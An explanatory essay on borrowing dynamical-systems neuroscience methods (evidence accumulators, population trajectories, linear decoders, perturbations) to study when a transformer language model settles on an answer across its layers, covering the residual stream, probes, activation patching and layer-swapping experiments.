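# Reading a transformer's decisions from its path through the layers: what dynamical systems neuroscience offers

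## What does it mean to read a decision from a trajectory?

Dynamical systems neuroscience studies how the joint activity of many neurons changes over time, and how those changes carry out computations such as weighing evidence or preparing a movement. Researchers treat the activity of all these neurons together as one point moving through a space of possible states. From the point's path, they try to infer which option an animal will choose and, in some experiments, when it decided. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, also has an internal state that changes in steps before it produces an output, so several groups have borrowed these methods to find out when a model settles on an answer or a plan.

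### A point that moves

In one task that neuroscientists give rats, loudspeakers on the left and right play clicks at random times. Once the sound stops, the rat gets water by turning toward the side that played more clicks. The rat has two options, and the evidence arrives in countable pieces.

If an experimenter records 100 neurons during this task and counts how often each one fires in a ten-millisecond window, the 100 counts, written as a vector, are the *population state* at that moment. The *state space* has 100 dimensions, one per neuron, and every possible population state is a point in it. The point moves as the counts change from one window to the next, and the sequence of points over a trial is a *trajectory*. Shenoy and Kao (2021) explain in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* that the activity of neurons is correlated, so a small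 number of variables can describe the dominant patterns. A *neural mode* is a direction in state space along which the population varies together.

A *decision variable* is a number computed from the state that measures how strongly it favours one option over the other. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. Suppose three neurons fire 6, 2 and 4 times, and their weights are +0.5, −1 and 0. The sum is 3 − 2 + 0 = +1, which mildly favours the right. If the counts change to 3, 5 and 4, the sum becomes −3.5, which strongly favours the left. The third neuron doesn't affect either sum because its weight is 0. Choosing the weights amounts to choosing one direction in state space, and the state can move a long way in perpendicular directions without changing the variable.

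So far this only describes where the point is. To say why it moves, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, write

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise.

Here z is the state, reduced to a few dimensions, u is the input (the clicks), and F is the rule that turns the two into a velocity. F(z, 0) is the velocity in silence, which depends only on the present state and is called the *autonomous dynamics*. The remainder, F(z, u) − F(z, 0), is the *input-driven dynamics*, the extra movement that a click causes. If the state drifts rightward at 0.2 units per second in silence and at 1.2 during a right click, the autonomous part is 0.2 and the input-driven part is 1.0. Random click times help because researchers can estimate the autonomous part from the gaps between clicks and the input-driven part from the clicks themselves.

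Some vocabulary follows from F(z, 0). A state where it equals zero is a *fixed point*: left alone, the system stays there. If the system also comes back after a small push, the fixed point is an *attractor*, and all the starting states from which the system ends up there form its *basin of attraction*. (An attractor can also be a whole set of states, such as a line.)

The split matters for decisions because it distinguishes a state that evidence is still changing from one that is changing through its own dynamics. In Shenoy and Kao's simplest model, the next state is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where the matrix A carries the state forward and the matrix B feeds in the input. The input term doesn't contain x, so a click has the same immediate effect whatever the state. A system that responds to clicks early in a trial and ignores them later needs an input-driven part that depends on the state,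 which this model lacks.

### Evidence that adds up to a bound

The *drift diffusion model* has that property in its simplest form. Psychologists have used it for decades to describe quick choices between two options, and *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains it for beginners. Noisy evidence accumulates in a single number, which starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each response. Its average speed is called the drift rate, which is high for easy stimuli. The decision ends when the number reaches a boundary. Boundaries that are far apart make choices slow but accurate, because noise alone rarely carries the number to the wrong one. A starting point nearer to one boundary biases the choice toward that response.

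DePasquale, Brody and colleagues (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, adapt the model to clicks. Leaving aside a few refinements, their accumulator a changes according to

da = λa dt + Δ(t) dt + noise,

where Δ(t) is the number of right clicks minus the number of left clicks at time t. The term λa is the autonomous part and Δ(t) the input-driven part. With λ below zero the total leaks away, so recent clicks count most; above zero it feeds on itself, so early clicks count most. At λ = 0 the accumulator simply keeps whatever the last click left in it, which is what a counter should do. Once a passes +B or −B, da becomes zero for the remainder of the trial. If the sound stops before that happens, the choice depends on which side of a criterion, usually near zero, the final value lies.

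For example, suppose λ = 0, B = 3 and the criterion is zero, and each click adds +1 (right) or −1 (left) plus a little noise.

| Click | Side | Noise | Accumulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | left | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | right | +0.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | right | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | right | +0.1 | 3.3 (past the bound) |
| 6 to 9 | left, four times | none | 3.3 |

The left speaker played five clicks and the right speaker four, so the correct answer is left. The model turned right because the last four clicks arrived after the accumulator had reached its bound, so they had no effect. With a bound of 10, the same clicks would have brought the accumulator down to −0.7, and the model would have turned left.

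### A transformer's two axes

A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four.) Each token becomes a vector, which a stack of layers then revises. A layer has two components. *Attention* brings in information from other token positions, and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes the vector at each position separately.

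Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The residual stream at one position is the transformer's nearest equivalent of a population state.

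After the last layer, the model converts this vector into word probabilities. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this step as softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), where LN rescales the final state h_L. The matrix W_U has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score, or *logit*. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If "right" scores 2 and "left" scores 1, then ignoring all other tokens, "right" has a probability of about 73%. The difference between the two logits can be used as a decision variable. Like the weighted sum of spike counts above, it is a weighted sum of the entries in the rescaled state, but the weights come from the model, so an experimenter doesn't have to guess them.

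The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. A ten-token prompt therefore gives a grid of 320 states, one for each layer at each position, each a list of 4,096 numbers. A trajectory can run through this grid across layers or across positions.

*Depth* is the position along the stack of layers within one forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. Researchers usually follow the trajectory through the layers at the last token of the prompt. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so only the last one has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next word from there.

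*Token position* is a token's place in the text. Each forward pass produces one new token, which the model appends to the input before running again. A model that answers with the single word "right" has one pass to reach that answer. If it first writes a 200-token tally of the clicks, it runs 200 passes of 32 layers each before it starts on the answer. "Halfway through the decision" could then mean layer 16 or token 100, and the two claims need different experiments.

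### Reading a state, and replacing it

A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's internal states. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter runs the network on many labelled examples, saves the state h at one layer, and fits weights W and offsets b so that softmax(Wh + b) predicts the label, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured. But in an untrained network for handwritten digits, random features were enough to cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Part of a probe's success can therefore come from the probe itself. One safeguard that Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers* is to retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels. If it still does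 well, it has been memorizing the labels.

Belinkov's larger worry is that a probe can find information the network never uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and broke the model's state down into thousands of separate features. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Deleting an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more than the shared ones did, so an experimenter who watched only the probe would have picked the wrong features as important.

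*Activation patching* directly tests whether a model uses an internal state by replacing that state and measuring how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the three runs required. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter saves its internal states. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces one state with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that state carried enough of the difference between the prompts to shift the answer in that context. The usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled so that the unpatched Colosseum run scores 0 and the Eiffel Tower run scores 1. If the logit difference is −4 in the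 Colosseum run and +4 in the Eiffel Tower run, a patched difference of +2 scores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

The result depends on how the experimenter makes the second prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the name of the landmark instead of swapping it for another. When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped names. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. Neuroscientists have the same problem, and theirs is arguably worse. Shenoy and Kao distinguish disturbances that move a population of neurons to a state it could reach naturally from those that force it into activity the circuit would not produce by itself. Most electrical or optical stimulation that isn't designed around the circuit's natural patterns is of the second kind.

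### Decodable, stabilized, committed

Reports about decisions in brains and models tend to slide between three claims.

A choice is *decodable* at some moment if a readout of the state at that moment predicts the final choice better than chance. A readout is any rule that turns a state into an estimate of the favoured option, such as a probe or the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to the states at earlier layers. A choice can be decodable very early. Luo and colleagues note that animals often begin to prepare one of the two responses before the stimulus starts, because of biases left over from previous trials. Later evidence can reverse that preparation.

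The readout has *stabilized* once it favours the option that is finally chosen and keeps favouring it until the run ends. Stabilization is a property of a single run, and it can be established only after the run is over. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore calls the stabilization time retrospective, and warns that naive rules for detecting it during the run can stop too early.

Calling a system *committed* is a counterfactual claim. It means that a specified class of changes to the evidence or to the system's state would no longer alter its choice.

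Two accumulators that differ only in their bounds, 3 and 10, can show the gap in the click run above. If both receive the first five clicks with the same noise, both pass through 1.2, 0.1, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.3. If the sound then stops, both turn right. Each accumulator's sign has been rightward since the first click, so the readout had stabilized by then, and over many trials that early sign would predict the choice better than chance. No analysis of these five values could tell the two accumulators apart. But if four more left clicks follow, the one with the bound at 3 still turns right, while the other drops to −0.7 and turns left. After the fifth click, only the accumulator with the bound at 3 was committed, and the two differed in how they would respond to further input.

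Whether a decision is safe also depends on the stated class of changes. Three extra left clicks would have moved the second accumulator to 0.3, still on the right-hand side, so its decision was safe against three clicks but not four. No number of clicks could move the first accumulator, but setting its value directly to −3.3 would make it turn left.

Language models have the same kind of gap. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* tracks how strongly a model's state favours each of a fixed set of answers while the model is still writing. That preference can settle on the eventual answer before the text ends, but the remaining text may still affect the answer. Testing whether it does requires changing the text or the state and seeing whether the answer changes.

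## Can a transformer's layers be treated as moments in time?

To treat a forward pass as a trajectory, something has to stand in for time, and the obvious candidate is the layer number. If h(l) is the residual stream at one token position after l layers, the residual update from the previous section becomes

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l), states at other positions),

where F_l is everything that layer l adds. Engineers use a formula of the same shape to follow a moving object when they know its velocity at every point.

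### Layers as steps of a differential equation

A differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) assigns a velocity to each place and time. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve one on a computer, takes the velocity at the current point, moves along it for a short time γ, and repeats:

x(t+γ) = x(t) + γ f(x(t), t).

If γf is a layer's output, this is the residual update. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018), Chen, Rubanova and colleagues made the idea widely known for residual networks, meaning any network whose layers add their output to their input. They credit earlier work from 2017 and 2018, and *Learning Dynamical Systems from Partial Observations* (2019) traces the link to a paper that the mathematician Weinan E published in 2017. Chen and colleagues also replaced the stack of layers with a continuous rule that an equation solver follows. On handwritten digits, their network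 had an error rate of 0.42%, against 0.41% for an ordinary residual network with almost three times as many parameters.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, extended this to transformers. A sentence has many tokens, so they treated each token as a particle and let the particles influence one another:

dx_i/dt = F(x_i, all particles, t) + G(x_i, t).

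Attention corresponds to F, the interaction between particles, and the MLP corresponds to G, which moves each particle separately. A transformer layer takes a step under F and then a step under G. A more accurate numerical method takes half a step under G, a full step under F, and then another half step under G. Lu and colleagues built a transformer on that pattern, and it beat the standard design with the same number of parameters.

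That result supports using the analogy to design models, but it doesn't show that an ordinary trained transformer follows a smooth path. Lu and colleagues define γF as whatever the attention component outputs, and by that definition any stack of additive layers is an Euler solver for some equation. *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) proves that token states approach the solution of a differential equation as the number of layers grows, provided that similar states receive similar updates. But a trained model has a fixed number of layers. The analogy is informative about real models only if each step is small and neighbouring layers follow similar rules, and both conditions need to be measured.

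### Every layer has its own rule

The equation for the rat's decision used a single F for the whole trial, whereas a transformer has one F per layer. The layers share a design, but each has its own learned weights, as Garcia (2026) points out in *No Free Swap*. The mathematics allows this, since f may depend on t. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026), for example, treats the weights as a control signal that varies with depth. But the idea of a fixed point is harder to apply when the function changes from layer to layer.

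Take a state that is a single number, and two layers:

- Layer A moves the state halfway toward 2, so F_A(h) = −0.5(h − 2).
- Layer B moves it halfway toward −2, so F_B(h) = −0.5(h + 2).

The value 2 is a fixed point of A and also an attractor. If A ran repeatedly, a state that started at 6 would go to 4, 3, 2.5 and on toward 2. But the network runs A once and then B. A state that starts at 2 stays there through A, and then B moves it to 0, so it would be wrong to conclude from the lack of movement at layer A that the state had come to rest.

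The example also shows that trajectories can draw together without approaching any resting place. If one run starts at 2 and another at 6, A moves them to 2 and 4, and B then moves them to 0 and 1. The gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2 to 1, although the two layers have no fixed point in common.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measures how the rules of real layers differ. For each layer in three models, it computes the *Jacobian*, the derivative of the layer's output state with respect to its input state. This matrix describes what the layer does to a very small disturbance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper compares the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the directions in which those disturbances come out. The overlap was about 0.04 at layer 2 and 0.70 at layer 29, where 1 would be complete overlap. Early layers therefore change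 a disturbance's direction, while late layers mostly preserve it. Much of this difference comes from training, because in an untrained copy of another model, OLMo 3 7B, all layers after the first already resembled late ones.

*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction in which attention writes to the residual stream has an average similarity of 0.89 between neighbouring layers. The rule therefore changes gradually with depth, at least in this respect.

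### Evidence that is there from the start

The rat hears its clicks one at a time. A transformer given the same clicks as text has all of them in the prompt before layer 1, and attention then carries information about them to the last token over many layers.

Two prompts could produce the same vector at the last token in one layer and different vectors there in the next, because the next step also depends on the other positions. A state that determines its own future therefore has to include every position, which means 40,960 numbers per layer for the ten-token prompt in the previous section. This larger state receives no input after the start, so all of its movement is autonomous in the sense of the previous section, although the rule still changes with each layer.

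Following only the last token is more practical, and the distinction between autonomous and input-driven movement still partly holds there. The last position can't affect the states at earlier positions, so those states act on it as an outside input that is fixed in advance for every layer. But a forward pass has nothing like the silent gaps between clicks, because attention runs at every layer and switching it off would disrupt the network's normal computation.

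*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) approximates the split by fitting each layer's update with functions that use only the token's own state. These fits pointed in almost the same direction as the full update. The leftover part was small, but the worse the fit, the more the model's output changed, with rank correlations often above 0.7 and as high as 0.95 in larger models. Some of the leftover may come from the limited kinds of function Yoo used, so it can't be equated with attention. Even so, a method that captures most of the movement can miss the part that decides the answer.

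### No noise, and not much time

The drift diffusion model relies on noise to explain why the same stimulus sometimes leads to different choices. A transformer's forward pass has no noise, so the same prompt and weights produce the same states. Chance enters only after the last layer, if the program samples the next token from the output probabilities. When a neuroscientist repeats a stimulus, the spread among trajectories reflects variability in the brain and in the recording. An experimenter can get a spread from a transformer only by changing the prompt, so that spread reflects differences in content.

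A pass through the layers is also short. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, or 64 steps if attention and MLP count separately. Researchers can't directly test claims about where such a model would end up if left to run, because it stops after the last layer. Some other models reuse one block of layers many times and so can run for longer. A transformer also has no states between layers. Researchers can draw a smooth curve through the measured points, but the network never computed the points in between.

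### A vector that keeps growing

In most current language models each component receives a normalized copy of the residual stream, rescaled to a standard size. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) writes the attention step as

a_l = SelfAttention_l(Norm(h_l)),

and adds a_l to the unnormalized h_l. Doubling h_l therefore leaves a_l the same. The component responds to the direction of the vector and hardly at all to its length.

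The state's length tends to increase through the layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the sum after L layers has a typical length of √L. After 4 layers the length is about 2, and a new perpendicular vector of length 1 turns the state by 27 degrees. After 100 layers the length is about 10, and the same vector turns it by 6 degrees, so later layers have to write larger vectors to turn the state as much. The length grows faster when the updates point along the existing state. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) found lengths up to 120 times those in a design that prevents the growth.

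This means that distances along a trajectory aren't on the same scale in early and late layers. It also makes "at rest" ambiguous. A state that grows longer at every layer but keeps the same direction never reaches a fixed point in the raw coordinates, yet the next component receives practically the same input each time. Dividing each state by its length before comparing layers, as *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) does for some of its measurements, solves this problem but discards the length.

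Some newer designs change the update. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, which replaces the running sum with a learned combination across depth, and Hyper-Connections, which uses several parallel streams. With Attention Residuals, the next state depends on more than the latest one, so the simple picture of a moving point would need revising.

### How continuous are the measured trajectories?

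In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) applied methods from neuroscience to this question. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and saved the last token's residual stream before every attention component and every MLP. This gave 64 states per passage, each with 4,096 coordinates, which they call units by analogy with recorded neurons. They then correlated each unit's values at one half-layer with its values at the next, across the passages.

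The correlations were above 0.8 for most units even in the first layers, and they rose with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts found this surprising because nothing in the architecture requires individual coordinates to be meaningful. But adding an update to the current value is enough to produce high correlations. If the update is uncorrelated with the current value and has three quarters of its standard deviation, the correlation between the old and new values is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. A network could therefore add a large, unrelated vector at every half-layer and still show the correlations seen in the first layers. The correlations confirm that layers revise the state instead of replacing it, which the equation already implies, but they are weak evidence for a smooth flow.

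They also measured the length of each step, ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖. It stayed roughly constant in early layers and then rose, most steeply in the last third, which they describe as acceleration. But the residual stream also grows with depth, so a longer step can be a smaller relative change. For example, a step of length 15 from a state of length 100 changes the state proportionally less than a step of length 4 from a state of length 10. In the same data, the angle between successive states shrank with depth, so the later steps were longer but changed the state's direction less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured step length relative to the state in the larger Llama 3.1 70B and found that it dropped sharply near the middle and stayed small until the last few layers.

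Mutual information, which captures non-linear as well as linear relations, fell sharply between successive early layers while the correlations were rising. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model shifts toward simpler, linear relations. However, their published formula sums probability densities without multiplying them by the area they cover. Densities fall when values spread out, so growing activations could cause some of the drop.

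Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, looked at whole bundles of trajectories. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token chunks, ran these through the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, and followed the last token of each. The trajectories stayed close to a common path. To predict a state τ layers after layer t, they used

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w.

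R(t)ᵀ expresses the state in terms of the directions along which the bundle spreads at layer t. Λ stretches each of these coordinates by as much as the bundle stretches between the two layers, and R(t+τ) turns the result to match the bundle's new orientation. The last term, w, is random noise whose variance grows by about 20% per layer. Even when the predictions left out this noise, a linear classifier could tell them from real states with only 46% to 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The description failed for an untrained GPT-2, so it reflects something the model learns in training. In Mistral 7B and the small Llama 3.2 models, the description held until the last layer, where the errors jumped.

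This is the best case for continuity, but it concerns the trajectories as a group. The predicted and actual clouds of points can match even when the predictions for individual trajectories are wrong. Sarfati and colleagues also state that the real trajectories are completely deterministic, and that the noise term w stands for everything their linear rule leaves out.

*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) shows why that matters, using the small model Pythia-160M. Quemy averaged the states that precede each vocabulary token, fitted a similar equation with separate coefficients for every layer, and generated artificial trajectories from it. With fresh noise at every layer, the artificial tokens were too close together, with about half the real spread in the middle of the network. When each artificial token instead kept the deviations of one real token through all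 the layers, the spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real one, except at the final step. So what the equation treats as noise carries a token's identity from layer to layer. The steps were also not quite linear, with a non-linear share of about 3% for the averages and 17% for individual states.

This is a serious limitation for reading decisions. Two click prompts that differ only in which side had more clicks would follow nearly the same average path, and the answer would be in the deviations from that path, which the stochastic equation treats as random. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that this individual variability carries the meaning of a text.

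### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

Another way to test the analogy is to swap two layers or replace one with a copy of the other. Only replacement tests whether the layers follow the same rule, because when steps are small, their order hardly matters even if the rules differ. With the toy layers, starting from 6, A then B gives 1, B then A gives 2, and A twice gives 3. If each layer moves only a tenth of the way to its target, the three results are 4.84, 4.88 and 5.24. Swapping the layers then changes the result by 0.04, while replacing B with a second A changes it by 0.40.

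Garcia ran both tests on trained models and measured how much the output probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Swapping layers never changed the output more than replacing them. In GPT-2 Medium, the layers in 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs could replace each other with a divergence below 0.10; the exception was the first pair, at 2.60. In Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, the average for neighbouring pairs was 1.13. The two models were tested on different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but GPT-2 Medium (the model behind most of *Lines of Thought*) looks like an unusually favourable case for the continuous picture.

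The Euler interpretation also implies that two half-sized steps should end near where one full step does, while two full steps should overshoot. Layer A takes a state from 6 to 4. Two half-sized steps under the same rule take it to 5 and then 4.25, whereas running A twice at full size takes it to 3. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on blocks of layers in trained models. Repeating a block at full strength usually made the model worse. Smaller steps did better and sometimes improved on the original model, by 2.64 percentage points on one knowledge test for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. However, the block had to be short. In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using four middle layers gave a gain of 0.55 points, using six gave a loss of 0.82, and treating all 28 layers as one block cut average accuracy from about 56% to 28%.

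These gains are fragile. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, found that an untrained loop did not significantly improve Qwen3-8B's performance on two mathematics tests. According to *CircuitProbe* (2026), moving a repeated block by one layer removes its benefit.

Convergence under smaller steps is weaker evidence for the Euler interpretation than it seems. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) cut an update into K smaller steps and found that the outputs converged at the rate theory predicts for Euler's method, even in a model that hadn't been trained to loop. But any smooth update would converge this way. The result shows that a differential equation exists for that block, but leaves open whether the network's own full-sized step lands near the equation's solution.

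Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, skipped or repeated every possible block of layers in Qwen3-8B to map where the model tolerates such changes. Accuracy collapsed when the block straddled layer 6. Skipping blocks past layer 25 barely hurt accuracy, and repeating layers 18 to 22 improved it. The map comes from one model and one benchmark, but it fits the pattern in the other results, where the rule changes slowly within stretches of layers and abruptly between them. Comparing states within a stretch is therefore reasonable, but fitting a single F to all the layers, as neuroscientists do for a whole trial, would average over plainly different rules.

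### What is easier than in a brain

In other respects, a transformer is far easier to study than a rat's brain. A neuroscientist records only a sample of the neurons involved, and each one spikes only occasionally. Many of the field's statistical methods are designed to infer a hidden state from such data while also estimating F. In a transformer, the experimenter can save every coordinate of every state, and the code and weights specify F_l. Methods that reduce thousands of dimensions to a few are still useful for plotting and finding patterns, but they aren't needed to infer a hidden state.

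Researchers can also compute derivatives across a transformer's layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers in Llama 3.1 8B to follow a tiny disturbance from the first layer to the last. Of 4,096 possible directions, the equivalent of about seven still had an appreciable effect at the end. No one can make that calculation for a cortex. However, the calculation holds only for small disturbances, and a real change in evidence may not be small.

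Interventions are easier in a transformer than in a brain. Replacing a state takes one more forward pass and no surgery, and everything upstream of the change stays identical if the software, hardware and settings are the same. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether one late click would have changed a rat's choice has to compare different trials and hope that the animal was in a similar state in each. With a model, the experimenter can rerun the same trial and change only the click.

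## How do neuroscientists read a choice while it is forming?

An animal makes each decision only once, and a single neuron's activity reveals little about it. A neuron that fires 20 times per second produces one spike on average in a 50-millisecond window, and by chance it often produces none or two. Neuroscientists traditionally repeated the task many times and averaged the recordings to reduce this noise. But if a monkey briefly favored left on one trial and then reached right, the average won't show it. Recording many neurons at once makes it possible to study a single trial, because the neurons' chance fluctuations partly cancel.

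### Building a choice decoder

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, read the choices of two monkeys from activity in premotor and motor cortex, the areas that prepare and produce movements. Each monkey touched the centre of a screen and saw two targets with barriers around them. After a delay of up to a second, a cue signalled the monkey to reach for a target. On *forced-choice* trials, a barrier blocked one target. On *free-choice* trials, the monkey could reach either target for the same reward. Electrodes picked up 96 to 196 signals at once, each from one neuron or a few.

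The decoder is a linear probe applied to spikes:

1. Smooth the spike counts, so that every 20 milliseconds of a trial gives one population state.
2. Collect the states from forced-choice trials and label each one left or right, according to where the monkey reached.
3. Find the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin.
4. On a new trial, measure at every moment how far the state lies from the boundary, and on which side. This signed distance is the decision variable.

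Suppose there are only two neurons. On left trials they fire about 9 and 3 times, and on right trials about 3 and 9 times. The boundary is the line where both fire equally often, and the signed distance from it is the second neuron's count minus the first's, divided by √2. If a new trial passes through (8, 4), (6, 6) and (4, 8), the decision variable goes from −2.8 to 0 to +2.8, which means the state moved from the left-choice side of the boundary to the right-choice side.

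Kaufman and colleagues used the same decoder weights for the whole trial. If the weights had changed from moment to moment, the decoded choice could have flipped without any change in the neural activity.

With this many signals, a classifier can find weights that separate its training trials by chance, so its accuracy must be measured on trials it wasn't trained on. Kaufman and colleagues trained the decoder on all but one of the forced-choice trials, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each trial. Its predictions 200 milliseconds before the movement were correct on 99% of trials for one monkey and 94% for the other.

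On a forced-choice trial the barriers determine which target the monkey chooses, so a decoder might still be picking up the sight of the barriers instead of the monkey's plan. On free-choice trials both targets are open, so the barriers don't determine the choice. The same decoder, without retraining, was right on 96% and 88% of these trials in the larger data sets, and on 80% in the two smaller ones. Training it on free choices instead did not improve its accuracy.

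### Changes of mind, and how to check them

On most free-choice trials, the decoded choice settled about as quickly as on forced trials and then didn't change. It swung from one side to the other on 13% of free-choice trials, compared with 2% of forced trials. Kaufman and colleagues counted a swing only if the decision variable was at least ten times as likely to come from a left trial as from a right trial at one moment, and the reverse was true at another.

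To show that such swings reflected real changes of plan, they gave the monkey reasons to change its plan. On some trials that began with both targets open, a barrier moved and blocked one of them at random. The monkey should already have been planning to reach for the blocked target about half the time, and the decoded choice swung on about half of the trials where the barrier moved. On other trials, a blocked target became available. The decoded choice swung on 40% of the trials where the monkey switched to the new target, but on only 5% of those where it kept to the old one. The other 60% of switches presumably came in the last 200 milliseconds before the movement, which the decoder didn't cover.

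Behaviour provided another check on the decoded plans. If a target became blocked around the time of the go cue, a monkey planning to reach for it should need extra time. One monkey was 68 milliseconds slower when the decoded plan pointed to the blocked target. The other was 24 milliseconds slower, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

In one of the seven data sets, the monkey was also slower to start when it had two open targets and had to move immediately. On the slowest of these trials, the decoded choice often began on the side that the monkey eventually rejected. Kaufman and colleagues call this indecision. But the monkeys also slowed down on some trials when they ignored a new target that appeared, and on those trials the decoded choice stayed steady. A decision variable for left against right can't show a delay in carrying out a settled plan.

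A linear decoder outputs a choice even when there is nothing to decide. Before the maze appeared, its output favored left in most data sets. Kaufman and colleagues checked that this bias didn't produce the changes of mind, which went from left to right about as often as from right to left. They also point out that the decision may happen in another brain area, with motor cortex only reflecting it.

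### Stopping the evidence at a chosen moment

A decoder can suggest that a monkey favours the left halfway through a trial, but the monkey usually reports its choice only at the end. To check such a prediction, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, made the monkey answer at the moment of interest. Two monkeys watched a cloud of flickering dots and judged whether it drifted left or right. The percentage of dots that moved together, called the *coherence*, set the difficulty. Every 10 milliseconds, a linear decoder computed a decision variable from the latest activity in premotor and motor cortex. Its weights came from earlier recordings, so it made all its predictions on new trials.

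The decision variable was measured in log odds, the same scale as the difference between two logits. At 0, both choices are equally likely, and at 3, the favoured one has a 95% chance. When the variable reached a preset value, the computer removed the dots and the monkey had to respond. Over 5,876 trials, the monkeys made the favoured choice about as often as the variable predicted, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points. The decoded value therefore worked as a measure of how likely the monkey was to make each choice at that moment.

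The experiment also showed how much information is lost by averaging across trials. On-screen motion alone predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's. Adding the average decision variable for that coherence and time raised accuracy by 2–3%. Adding the value from the individual trial raised accuracy by more than 10%.

In a second experiment, the computer stopped the dots whenever the decision variable had clearly changed sign. It detected 2,712 of these changes. They were more common early in the trial and when the motion was weak, and they corrected more errors than they introduced. Earlier behavioural studies had found the same patterns in changes of mind. Peixoto and colleagues had trained the decoder only on final choices, so the training did not build in these patterns. However, in one monkey the choices after a change of sign were less predictable than the decision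 variable implied, with an average error of 9.3 points. That monkey's choices depended on how the variable had reached its value as well as on the value itself.

The third experiment tested how the monkeys responded to new evidence. When the decision variable reached 1, 2, 3 or 4 in either direction, the computer added a 200-millisecond pulse of extra motion to the left or right. The pulses were kept weak, at 2% coherence for one monkey and 4.5% for the other, so that the monkeys wouldn't change their strategy. Across almost 40,000 trials, the pulses slightly shifted the decision variable and the choices in the direction of the added motion.

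The shift was smaller when the decision variable was already far from zero, and also smaller late in the trial. Because values far from zero take longer to reach, Peixoto and colleagues compared trials of similar duration to isolate the effect of the decision variable, and trials with similar values to isolate the effect of time. Both effects remained. An accumulator that only adds up evidence would respond equally to every pulse. One with a fixed bound would respond less near the bound, but time would make no further difference. The results fit a bound that moves closer as the trial goes on, or a growing urgency to decide that has the same effect.

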